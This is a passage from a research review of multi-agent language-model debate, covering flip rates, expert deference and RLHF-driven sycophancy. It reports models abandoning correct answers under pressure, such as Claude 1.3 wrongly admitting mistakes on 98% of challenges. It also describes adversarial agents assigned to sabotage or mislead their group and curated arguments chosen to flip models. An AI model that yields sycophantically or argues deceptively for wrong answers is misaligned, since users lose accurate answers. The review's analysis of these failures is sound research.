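*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models answered one of its questions incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly.

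### The break-even rule

Voting weights tell a model what to do when it sees only its peers' answers. In a debate it also sees their reasoning, which may help it judge who is right. To find out how good that judgement has to be, consider the strong model and one weak model over 100 questions, again with independent errors:

| | Weak model right | Weak model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong model right** | 54 | 36 |
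| **Strong model wrong** | 6 | 4 |

The strong model can lose answers only on the 36 questions that it alone gets right, and it can gain answers by yielding only on the 6 that the weak model alone gets right. If it wrongly yields on a share f of the 36 and accepts the correction on a share c of the 6, it benefits from the debate when

6c > 36f, or c > 6f

The strong model must therefore accept valid corrections at more than six times the rate at which it yields wrongly. If it gives up 10% of the disputes in which it is right, it must accept over 60% of the valid corrections. If it gives up more than a sixth, it loses accuracy even if it accepts every valid correction. A sixth of those 36 disputes is 6 answers, or 6.7% of the 90 that the strong model had right, so a flip rate that sounds low can cancel out any benefit from debate.

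The rule agrees with the earlier calculation, in which the strong model's answer was six times as likely to be correct as that of a single weak dissenter. A model that yields regardless of who is right will abandon six correct answers for every one it fixes. To gain from debate, it has to tell valid objections from invalid ones. If it accepted 80% of valid corrections and yielded wrongly in 5% of the other disputes, it would gain 4.8 correct answers and lose 1.8, finishing at 93% accuracy.

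The required ratio depends on how many questions both models get right, because the 36 and the 6 can rise or fall by the same amount without changing either model's accuracy. If the weak model alone were right on 3 questions, the strong one alone would be right on 33, and the ratio would be 11. If the weak model alone were right on 10, the strong one alone would be right on 40, and the ratio would be 4. A weaker partner is therefore most useful when it correctly answers questions that the stronger model gets wrong, even if its overall accuracy is no higher.

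When ChatGPT and LLaMA disagreed in their 2023 debates on e-CARE, ChatGPT was right 2.6 times as often as LLaMA. To break even, ChatGPT therefore had to accept valid corrections at 2.6 times the rate at which it gave up correct answers. By the earlier rough estimate, the actual ratio was about 0.8.

### How models weigh contrary advice

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) directly compares language models with the probabilistic ideal. A model chose an option and then received advice from another model. The study compared the model's confidence in its first choice after the advice with the confidence an ideal observer would have, given the model's initial confidence, the advice and the adviser's accuracy.

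Compared with the ideal, the models favoured their earlier answer too much when they could see it, and lost too much confidence in their choice when advice contradicted it. The same model can therefore keep its answer too often in one setting and yield too easily in another, depending on what its prompt shows.

A debate prompt usually shows a model its own answer and a peer's, with labels to identify them. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested the effect of removing those labels. They ran debates among five copies of the same model, in which each copy read one other copy's response. When the two disagreed, they recorded how often the copy adopted the peer's answer and how often it kept its own. Copies of a model are equally accurate, so their answers deserve equal weight, and the two rates should be about equal over many questions.

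With the usual labels, they often weren't. Choi and colleagues tested five open models on four question sets, and in 18 of the 20 combinations the copies adopted their peer's answer more often than they kept their own. The anonymous version removed the labels and presented the two responses in random order. These are the results, in per cent, on MMLU's professional medicine questions:

| Model | Labelled: adopts peer's | Labelled: keeps own | Anonymous: adopts peer's | Anonymous: keeps own |
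|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 54.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4 | 48.6 | 40.8 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9 | 27.4 | 49.8 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0 | 19.2 | 51.2 | 48.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8 | 38.2 | 50.9 | 47.3 |

With labels showing whose answer was whose, Qwen2.5-32B followed its peer four times as often as it kept its own answer. Without them, it did each about half the time. The labels may not explain the whole change, because the standard prompt always put the model's own response first and the peer's second, while the anonymous prompt shuffled them. Some of the original deference may have been a preference for the last response.

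One of their examples concerns a seven-month-old with persistent diarrhoea after a bowel infection. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B correctly diagnosed a temporary shortage of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer also blamed the cow's milk formula, but then chose fructose intolerance, which has nothing to do with milk. With labels, the first copy repeated its reasoning and reached the right diagnosis again, then switched to fructose intolerance because of its peer's opinion. In the anonymous version, it kept the correct answer.

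Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model of how beliefs change. An agent holds a certain amount of belief in each option. Reading a response adds weight to that response's option, and the agent then answers at random in proportion to the totals. If T is the total over all options, then

chance of adopting the peer's answer = (belief in peer's answer + weight on peer) / T

chance of keeping its own = (belief in own answer + weight on self) / T

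The difference between the two chances comes partly from the agent's beliefs and partly from the weights. Among copies of one model, the beliefs cancel out on average, so any remaining gap comes from unequal weights. Between a strong and a weak model, the beliefs don't cancel out, and the weights shouldn't be equal. In the four-option example, the strong model's answer deserves more than twice the weight of the weak one's. Hiding the labels removes any excess deference to a peer, but it also keeps a strong model from giving its own answer the extra weight it deserves, because the model can't tell which answer is its own.

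Anonymity protected correct answers more than it blocked corrections. With anonymity, copies of Qwen2.5-32B answering the medical questions abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, and corrected a wrong answer when the peer was right 14.9% less often. Yet accuracy changed little across the models and question sets on which Choi and colleagues compared it. Both results can hold if the copies seldom disagree or if the changed answers rarely alter the majority vote.

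Their belief model also predicts no general gain in accuracy from debate. If every copy has the same chance of giving the correct answer, reading another copy's answer leaves that chance unchanged on average. The proof assumes that all agents answer with the same probabilities, which isn't true of a strong and a weak model. Under the same belief model, a strong agent that is right 90% of the time would become less accurate on average after reading answers from one that is right 60% of the time, unless the weaker agent's reasoning gave it useful information beyond the answer.

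Choi and colleagues also looked at five cases in which Llama-3.1-8B kept a correct answer in the labelled debate but lost it in the anonymous one. In four of them, it treated the responses as equally credible and settled on the wrong one. The researchers attribute these failures to the model's limits rather than to anonymity, but the cases suggest that labelling a model's own answer can sometimes help it keep that answer.

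A label could also tell a model that its peer is an expert. In a further test, Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B different roles, including a doctor and a general assistant. On medical questions, the other copies adopted the doctor's answer in 52.2% of disagreements and the assistant's in 64.3%, and anonymity reduced both rates by a third. The copies therefore showed no special deference to the doctor, but they had no good reason to, since the two roles were about equally accurate, at around 80%. The standard prompt also describes a response only as another agent's opinion and doesn't name the agent's role.

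### Telling a team who the expert is

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu and colleagues told teams outright which member knew most. The teams did three exercises from research on human groups. In two, they ranked 15 items by their value for survival after a crash on the moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, they ranked four candidates for student president. Each team had four members, drawn from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The members first answered alone, then talked for four rounds, and a majority vote on their final answers decided the result.

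In the main version, Pappu and colleagues made one member the expert by giving it privileged information, such as the official reasoning about each survival item. The expert was therefore better informed, but not necessarily more capable. To find out why teams did worse than the expert, they split the shortfall into two parts. The identification gap is how much the team improves when it is told who the expert is, and the leveraging gap is how far it still falls short of the expert working alone.

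The table gives the average ranking error, which adds up how many places each item is from its correct position. Lower is better.

| Exercise | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.03 | 25.08 | 25.35 | 16.22 |
| Yacht | 21.38 | 31.83 | 30.59 | 19.11 |
| Student president | 2.60 | 6.13 | 4.57 | 1.78 |

Naming the expert made almost no difference on the moon and yacht exercises, so most of the shortfall there was a leveraging gap. On the student election, naming the expert removed a good part of the shortfall. The last column is a control in which all four members had the expert's information. Those teams did about as well as a single expert, so the losses came from mixing informed and uninformed members rather than from discussion alone.

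The prompt that named the expert explicitly told the team to start from the expert's complete ranking and to change it only for specific reasons. The researchers then ran an automatic prompt optimiser on the moon exercise, which produced an instruction to copy the expert's ranking exactly unless there was a very strong case for a change. This reduced the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, still higher than the expert's 13.6 in the same test. The models could therefore defer much more than they did by default.

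Pappu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro label the turns in which members disagreed with the expert. Two human annotators checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of its labels. The researchers then correlated the number of each type of turn with the team's shortfall, using 28 to 30 conversations per exercise. A positive correlation means that type of turn was more common in teams that fell further short.

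| Behaviour | Moon | Yacht | Student president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert accommodates the others | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Expert holds its position | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Non-expert proposes a compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Non-expert defers to the expert | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |

The first row comes closest to measuring wrongful yielding, because it counts turns in which the expert changed its advice to suit less informed members. In one yacht conversation, a non-expert argued that a small radio had little immediate value for survival. The expert agreed and moved it from fourth place to sixth. On the moon and student exercises, teams fell further short the more often this happened. None of the yacht correlations is statistically significant.

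These correlations don't prove that accommodation caused the losses. A team that starts with larger disagreements has more occasions to compromise and is also further from matching the expert. Each set of conversations combines three kinds of team (all Haiku, all GPT-4o-mini and half of each), so a model that compromises often and ranks poorly could produce the same pattern. Because a vote decides the outcome, three non-experts can also outvote an expert that never gives way.

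Larger teams fell further short of their expert. Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight, and the correlation between team size and shortfall ranged from 0.32 to 0.59 across the exercises. It was positive and significant even when the team knew who the expert was. Each extra member added a voice and a vote but little evidence, because it was another copy of one of the same two models and lacked the expert's information. The non-experts' growing influence was therefore unjustified, by the reasoning about copies.

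The same tendency may protect a team from a bad member. In another experiment, no one had expert information, but the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. Performance barely suffered. Pappu and colleagues suggest that teams dilute an unusual view whether it is the best in the group or the worst. The evidence is limited, with only three runs per condition. The other members may also have known enough about survival to recognise bad advice.

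### The shortfall against the best single model

Pappu and colleagues' headline shortfall of 6.3% to 41.1% comes from a separate set of experiments, in which teams of four different models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The expert on each question is a member that answered it correctly, if there was one, so teams are compared with an ideal team that always chooses a correct answer when a member has given one. According to the paper's summary, the range applies to teams that knew who the expert was, but the formula for it uses the accuracy of teams that did not.

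The table compares the per cent of questions the teams answered correctly with the results of more practical alternatives. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult academic questions.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team, expert not named | Best single model | Team, expert named | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
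| MMLU-Pro | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

On four of the five benchmarks, the teams scored at most two points below the best single model, a difference too small to mean much with 100 questions per benchmark. The 41.1% comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where the team scored 28% and its best member, GPT-5, scored 29%. The other three members scored between 12.5% and 15%, and a vote without discussion scored only 14%. Discussion doubled that score, most likely because the weaker models often switched to GPT-5's answers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that weaker members generally make a strong one perform worse.

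MATH-500, a set of competition problems, is the exception. GPT-4o-mini scored 73.5% alone, and its team, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo (33.5% alone) and Claude 3 Haiku (37.5% alone), scored 63%. But a vote without discussion scored only 61%, so the weaker models could have caused the loss by outvoting GPT-4o-mini, even if it never changed its answer. Other discussion formats scored higher. Peer debate in the style of Du and colleagues reached 70%, and a version in which members could abstain reached 71%.

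When the researchers told the team which model was the expert, the team scored higher than its best single model on four benchmarks. The comparison is unfair because the researchers used the answer key to choose the expert for each question, which a group in ordinary use could not do. The SimpleQA prompt even described the expert's answer as known to be correct, and the team then scored 60.0% out of a possible 62.3%.

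On Humanity's Last Exam, the team was pointed to a correct member whenever there was one. It would have scored 47.5% if it had always followed the pointer, but it scored 36%, only about seven points more than GPT-5 alone. GPT-5 was right on about 29 questions, and on roughly 18 others it was wrong but a model with lower overall accuracy had the answer. At least some of the team's shortfall must therefore have come from questions on which it failed to accept a correct answer from a weaker member.

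## Does a weaker model win by arguing well?

A weaker model may win a dispute because its argument is persuasive, like the objection about the food in the party-venue example, but some of the earlier results suggest that it doesn't need a good argument. ChatGPT often conceded to LLaMA, which hardly argued. GPT-4o copies changed their own answers more often when they saw their peers' reasoning as well as their answers, but the increase was less than 4 percentage points.

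Nikeghbal and colleagues designed their flip-rate test to separate the effect of an argument from that of the disagreement that normally comes with it. They sampled 2,052 questions evenly from MMLU's 57 subjects and used arguments of one, three, five or ten sentences. The prompt introduced each argument only as reasoning in favour of another option. No user told the model that it was wrong, and no group claimed to agree on a different answer. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes, although the models could still reason in their replies.

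In the basic version, each model faced arguments it had written in a separate session. The table gives the flip rates in per cent, averaged over the four argument lengths, with and without a note that the argument was the model's own. The last column gives the percentage-point change in flip rate from one-sentence to ten-sentence arguments without the note.

| Model | Source not stated | Labelled as the model's own | One sentence to ten |
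|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 97.8 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8 | 80.4 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3 | 83.0 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3 | 54.3 | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 30.4 | −3.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0 | 24.0 | −2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5 | 20.3 | −3.4 |

The quality of the argument can hardly have mattered for Llama-3.1-8B, since almost any text in favour of another option was enough to make it flip. Within the Qwen family, the flip rate fell steadily as size increased, from 64.3% to 17.5%. Size predicted the flip rate poorly across families. Llama-3.3-70B flipped nearly twice as often as Qwen3.5-9B, although it has about eight times as many parameters and nearly the same share of questions qualified for each (80% and 81%). Models that know about the same amount can therefore differ greatly in how often they flip.

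Telling a model that it had written the argument raised the flip rate for all seven models, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. The text was identical in both versions, so the quality of the argument can't explain the difference. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that models tend to stay consistent with statements presented as their own.

The experiment has no control in which the models answered again without seeing an argument, so some of the flips may have had nothing to do with the argument. The second request also asked for the correct answer in light of the new reasoning, which may have hinted that the answer should change. These problems affect the absolute flip rates more than the comparisons between arguments, because every version used nearly the same request.

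### Weaker sources against stronger targets

Nikeghbal and colleagues also challenged each model with the other six models' ten-sentence arguments, without saying where the arguments came from. The next table compares the resulting flip rates with those for the model's own ten-sentence arguments. The last column shows flip rates for a curated set of especially effective arguments.

| Model challenged | Its own arguments | Other models' arguments | Curated arguments |
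|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.8 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.9 | 61.7 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8 | 48.8 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.3 | 15.5 | 23.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 20.7 | 18.1 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 15.7 | 13.6 | 28.1 |

GPT-5.1 was probably the most accurate of the seven models, since it had the largest share of qualifying questions, at 89%. If so, its six opponents were all weaker, and their arguments made it abandon 15.5% of its correct answers. Its own arguments made it abandon 21.3%, so it was more vulnerable to an equally capable opponent than to weaker ones.

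A rate of 15.5% can still do harm. In the earlier example, where the strong model is 90% accurate and the weak one 60%, a strong model that gave up 15.5% of the disputes in which it was right would have to accept 93% of the valid corrections to stay at 90%. Real disputes might turn out differently, because debaters normally defend answers they reached themselves, whereas these models defended options the experimenters had assigned.

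Across all combinations of target, source and subject, the identity of the challenged model (the target) explained 76.7% of the variance in flip rates, and the identity of the source explained 12.0%. These shares depend on which models were tested. The targets abandoned between about 14% and 99% of their correct answers, and such a wide spread leaves little of the variance to other factors. For someone who has already picked a strong model for a debate, the choice of its partner may matter more than 12% suggests.

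Nikeghbal and colleagues also calculated how persuasive each model was by averaging its success against the six others. Llama-3.1-8B's arguments flipped 24% of answers, while those of GPT-5.1, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-35B each flipped at least 57%. The gap suggests that the weakest model argues far worse than the strongest ones, but the averages cover different targets because each excludes the model making the arguments. Llama's average therefore leaves out the easiest target, while GPT-5.1's leaves out one of the hardest.

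Based on the flip rates in the table, a source of average persuasiveness would score about 40% against Llama's six targets and about 54% against GPT-5.1's. The choice of targets therefore accounts for about 14 of the 33 or more points between the two models. The remaining 19 or so probably reflect Llama's worse arguments. However, the two models' arguments don't cover the same cases, because Llama refused 41.3% of the requests to defend a wrong option and GPT-5.1 refused almost none.

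Llama's 24% is three-fifths of the 40% that an average source would score. If its arguments were three-fifths as effective as an average source's against every target, they would make GPT-5.1 abandon about 9% of its correct answers. This is only a rough estimate, and the published figures are inconsistent. Nikeghbal and colleagues write that each target's flip rate varied by no more than 10 points across sources, but then Llama's average would have to be at least about 32%, not 24%.

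*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a clear case of a weak model arguing against a strong one. Meta's Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, argued for a wrong option on MMLU questions that DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from 2025, had answered correctly. R1 switched to the wrong option in 8.2% of cases. The true rate may be somewhat different because the correct answer was always option A and the wrong one always option D, and models can favour certain letters. When the researchers swapped the two positions, the absolute rates changed but the differences between models remained.

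The same experiment paired seven models with one another, testing three of them both with and without their reasoning modes. Weaker targets yielded more often to almost every source, while weaker sources were only slightly less persuasive than stronger ones. This experiment and the one by Nikeghbal and colleagues therefore both suggest that a strong model's resistance depends more on its own ability than on its opponent's. One reason may be that stronger models are better at telling good arguments from bad ones. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* found that weaker models in the logic-puzzle debates were poor at assessing the quality of others' opinions.

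### Length, confidence and shared reasoning

Longer arguments did not help against the strongest targets. In Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-35B flipped slightly less often on ten-sentence arguments than on one-sentence ones, though none of the three declines was statistically significant. Only the two smaller Qwen models flipped clearly more often on the longer arguments. A longer wrong argument may give a capable model more errors to catch, while a less capable model may treat the extra claims as more support for the wrong option.

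Zhao and colleagues found that longer messages were much more persuasive to a small model. Hunyuan-7B, a small reasoning model from Tencent, gave Qwen2.5-7B arguments for wrong options. Qwen adopted the wrong option in 46.3% of cases when Hunyuan sent only its final argument, and in 65.8% when Hunyuan also sent the reasoning that led to it.

To find out whether the content of the reasoning caused this rise, the researchers replaced it with other text:

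| Text sent with the argument | Wrong option adopted (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3 |
| Hunyuan's own reasoning | 65.8 |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 62.3 |
| Random words and symbols of the same length | 61.6 |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning on the same question | 32.4 |

Filler produced most of the increase that real reasoning did, so Qwen was mainly responding to something other than logic. Content still mattered, because Gemini's reasoning made the argument less persuasive than no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues attribute this drop to flawed or contradictory reasoning. Another possibility is that Gemini, a much stronger model, sometimes noted in its reasoning that the assigned answer was wrong.

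The filler result is weak evidence about strong targets. Both models in the test are small, and Qwen had to reply with a single letter, so it couldn't work through the argument before deciding. Nikeghbal and colleagues let their models reason in the reply. Replies ran to about 1,800 characters when a model kept its answer and 1,150 when it switched. Writing out a defence may help a model keep its answer, or a model that is already going to keep its answer may have more to explain.

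Zhao and colleagues found that targets were more resistant with their reasoning modes on. Across the factual questions, turning on reasoning reduced how often targets adopted the wrong option by 3.4 percentage points when the source sent only its argument. The reduction was 10.4 points when the source also sent its reasoning. A strong model with its reasoning mode on might therefore have lower flip rates than Nikeghbal and colleagues measured.

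Reasoning did not reliably make a source more persuasive when the source kept it private. With reasoning mode on, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 8.7 points less persuasive on average, Qwen3-32B was 2.4 points less persuasive, and Hunyuan-7B was 1.7 points more persuasive. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model that thinks at length about a false claim may let conflicting points into its argument. Sending the reasoning along with the argument raised the average persuasion rate by 21 points. In a peer debate where models share their full reasoning, a small reasoning model might therefore be more persuasive than its solo accuracy suggests.

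A confident tone may also help a weaker model. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tests a calm explanation of a true answer against a confident, emotional defence of a false one. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One question is whether sharks can get cancer. They can, but the debater defending the false answer insisted that their unique immune system prevents it. A third copy of the same model read both answers in random order, chose one and rated its confidence. The researchers repeated this with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and with length limits from 30 to 300 words.

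Their measure gives more weight to confident errors. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20 of 100 questions with a confidence of 0.9 each time, and right on the other 80 with a confidence of 0.6. Its ordinary error rate is 20%, but the weighted rate is

(20 × 0.9) / (20 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.6) = 27%.

For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. With higher limits, the rate rose again for Mistral's 7B model but stayed fairly low for Microsoft's Phi-4, the 14B model that remained confident in many of its wrong choices. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers give too little detail to separate truth from falsehood, while very long ones leave more room for rhetoric.

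The experiment doesn't show that the confident tone caused the errors, because the confident debater always defended the false answer and no version had two calm debaters. People also commonly believe TruthfulQA's false answers, so the judge may have chosen them for their content. A single model played all three roles, and the judge gave no answer of its own before the debate, so the results concern susceptibility to falsehoods in general rather than yielding to a weaker peer.

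Nikeghbal and colleagues counted words such as "clearly" and "definitely" and found more of them in arguments that failed to change a model's answer than in those that succeeded. The model's own uncertainty was more informative, since the initial answers it later abandoned contained more hedging. Some of these changes may therefore have been reasonable responses to doubt. These are only correlations, and a topic with no clear answer could produce both hedged answers and cautious arguments.

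### Subjects where a wrong argument is hard to refute

Flip rates varied greatly by subject, from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes, averaged over the seven models, the four lengths and both labels. Security studies (80.6%), professional law (74.7%) and virology (69.2%) were also near the top. Eight of the ten subjects with the lowest rates were in science, technology or mathematics.

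Nikeghbal and colleagues suspect that claims that follow from definite rules are easier for a model to check. They also found that models agreed to argue for a wrong option more often in subjects with high flip rates. This may be because there are more plausible arguments for wrong answers in those subjects.

The average for elementary mathematics probably overstates how often stronger models give up correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned about 97.5% of its correct answers overall. If it gave up a similar share in elementary mathematics, the other six models abandoned only about 8% there on average. A strong model may therefore be fairly unlikely to yield to a weaker one's arguments on simple calculations, but much more likely to yield on questions of law or ethics.

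In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a peer persuaded the target by answering a different question. The target had to choose which animals most pandemic influenza viruses have come from: pigs, wild birds, bats or humans. The peer argued for humans because a virus must adapt to people and spread between them before it can cause a pandemic. The target worked through this at length in its reasoning mode and switched to humans. The peer's point about adaptation is true, but it explains how a virus becomes pandemic rather than where it came from. A target that checks only whether a peer's statements are accurate can miss this kind of error.

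Targets were also easier to move on questions of opinion than on questions of fact. Llama-3-8B moved DeepSeek-R1 by one step, such as from support to neutral, on 10.9% of contested claims, compared with 8.2% on factual questions. The gap became much larger when other small models relayed the argument in their own words. With two relaying models, the rate was 31.7% or 22.2% on opinion questions, depending on their order, and 8.2% or 10.0% on factual questions. Only the factual figures measure wrongful yielding, because a model can change its view on a contested claim without making an error.

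### Choosing the best of many arguments

A weaker debater could improve its chances by writing several arguments and using the best. Nikeghbal and colleagues' curated set gives some idea of how much this could help. For each question, they pooled the models' arguments and kept the one that had made the most models abandon a correct answer. Faced with these arguments, Qwen3.5-9B abandoned 69.4% of its correct answers, compared with 45.8% when faced with its own arguments, and Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 28.1%, compared with 15.7%. GPT-5.1's rate rose only from 21.3% to 23.6%, which was not statistically significant.

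GPT-5.1's own arguments are a hard baseline to beat, though. The six weaker models' arguments had flipped it only 15.5% of the time, and the curated set flipped it about 8 points more often. A weak debater would still have trouble reproducing this gain, because most of the curated arguments came from strong models. GPT-5.1 wrote 24.4% of them and Llama-3.1-8B wrote 3.7%.

In choosing the arguments, the researchers also had two advantages that a debater usually lacks. They knew which arguments had worked, and they scored the set on the same models they had used to choose it, so some of the gain may disappear with new targets. They could also pick whichever wrong option was easiest to defend, whereas an honest debater has to defend the answer it believes. However, the set favours arguments that moved many models. A debater that could repeatedly test its arguments on GPT-5.1 alone might find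 ones that work better against it.

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, studied a debater that deliberately misleads its group. One such agent, arguing coherently and confidently, lowered the group's accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. The attack could become stronger when the agent chose the best of several candidate arguments or looked up supporting documents, even poor ones. Adding more agents or rounds did not reliably help.

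These losses come from one persuasive dissenter that deliberately argues for a wrong answer every time and never concedes. An honest weaker model is often right and can be corrected when it is mistaken, so the losses don't measure how much harm its mistakes do. The group's accuracy also combines the losses of all its members, so the strongest one may have kept its answer more often than the total suggests.

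### Who persuades whom in a debate

When both models can reply, the stronger one can answer a bad argument. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, debated questions about cause and effect. Qwen3 was more accurate before the debate. When they disagreed, the models changed wrong answers to right ones far more often than the reverse. R1 accepted its partner's answers more readily, but Qwen3 also corrected many of its own mistakes, and it defended its correct answers much better than R1 did. The weaker model's arguments therefore helped the stronger one, which was usually able to distinguish good ones from bad.

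*CRAwDAD* also describes Qwen3's answers as more persuasive to a non-expert reader, even when they were wrong. This would have helped Qwen3 win disputes whether or not it was right, so its success in defending correct answers may be due partly to presentation and not only to knowledge. A fairer test of argument quality would pair a stronger model with a weaker one that argues better.

*A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* comes closer to such a case. Three models, GPT-4.1, Qwen-VL and Grok-4.20-Fast, diagnosed plant diseases from photographs and then discussed their diagnoses. The researchers counted how often each model credited another's reasoning for a change of diagnosis. Grok was among the least accurate of the three, yet Qwen-VL credited it 324 times and GPT-4.1 credited it 122 times, while Grok credited the other two only 27 times in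 total.

The researchers conclude that a confident model sways its peers whether or not it is right. But the counts include changes for the better as well as for the worse, and they don't account for how often each pair disagreed. Grok also revised its verdict in only 1.3% of cases. If two models disagree and one almost never changes its verdict, any agreement they reach will nearly always be on that model's answer, however poor its arguments.

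## Is the deference a product of training on human feedback?

The usual explanation for yielding is that training on human feedback teaches an assistant to agree with users, and that it then agrees with other models in a debate too. To turn a base model into an assistant, developers first train it on example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses and choose the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the assistant towards responses that score highly. If raters favour responses that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly and the assistant learns to agree.

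### What raters reward

Much of the early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers, even when they had stated high confidence in them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

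The researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data to see whether raters had encouraged this. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then used these features to predict which response people had preferred. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Raters also favoured truthful responses.

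Sharma and colleagues next generated several responses to each prompt and kept the one that scored highest with the reward model used for Claude 2. As they chose from more responses, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The chosen responses were less truthful than those the same reward model picked when prompted to favour truthfulness.

### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when agreement should increase. In an idealised version of RLHF, training changes the probability of each response as follows:

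new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Suppose a user states a false belief, every response that agrees with it earns a reward of A, and every response that corrects it earns a reward of C. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × (A − C)), where β measures how strongly training optimizes for reward.

If β × gap is 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 2.7. A model that agreed 20% of the time before training would then agree 40% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 2.7%. If β × gap is −1, the first model's rate falls from 20% to 8%. Training of this kind can therefore amplify or reduce an existing tendency, but it has little effect on a model that almost never agrees with the false belief.

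The gap depends on the raters. In the standard model of their choices, the difference in reward between two responses equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. A few lopsided comparisons can therefore outweigh many close ones. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth pair because its agreeing response is absurd. The average log-odds is

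(9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 = −0.09

The reward then slightly favours correction on average, even though agreement wins most pairs.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because it can seem more supportive, or because they may share the user's misconception. They used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts in which a user expressed a mistaken belief or doubt about an answer. On 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. An RLHF-trained model also agreed with users' mistakes more often than the fine-tuned model it came from.

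These results support the account's claims about users. They also show that RLHF should discourage agreement on most prompts of this kind. However, the theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. The researchers also instructed a model to write the agreeing and correcting responses, which may differ from those it would give without such instructions.

### From users to peers

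Raters in these studies judged how an assistant treated its user, and nobody rewarded it for agreeing with another model. But debate scripts often put peers' responses in the user's turn, so a model that has learned to agree with whatever appears there may agree with its peers too.

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) attribute sycophancy between debating agents to biases that models acquire in training. They define this sycophancy as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agents' task. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. When the agents initially disagreed and at least one was correct, 55–86% of two-agent debates and 27–52% of three-agent debates failed to end in unanimous agreement on the correct answer. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen scored 85.5% alone and Llama 85.0%, but the two together scored 81.0%.

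The failure rate also counts debates in which a correct agent kept its answer and its peer refused to accept it, so it does not measure yielding alone. The researchers also varied how agreeable the agents were, using eight prompts that ranged from very independent to very accommodating. More agreeable debaters failed more often to reach the correct answer. But these differences came from the prompts rather than from different training, so the experiment provides little evidence about where a model's unprompted agreeableness comes from.

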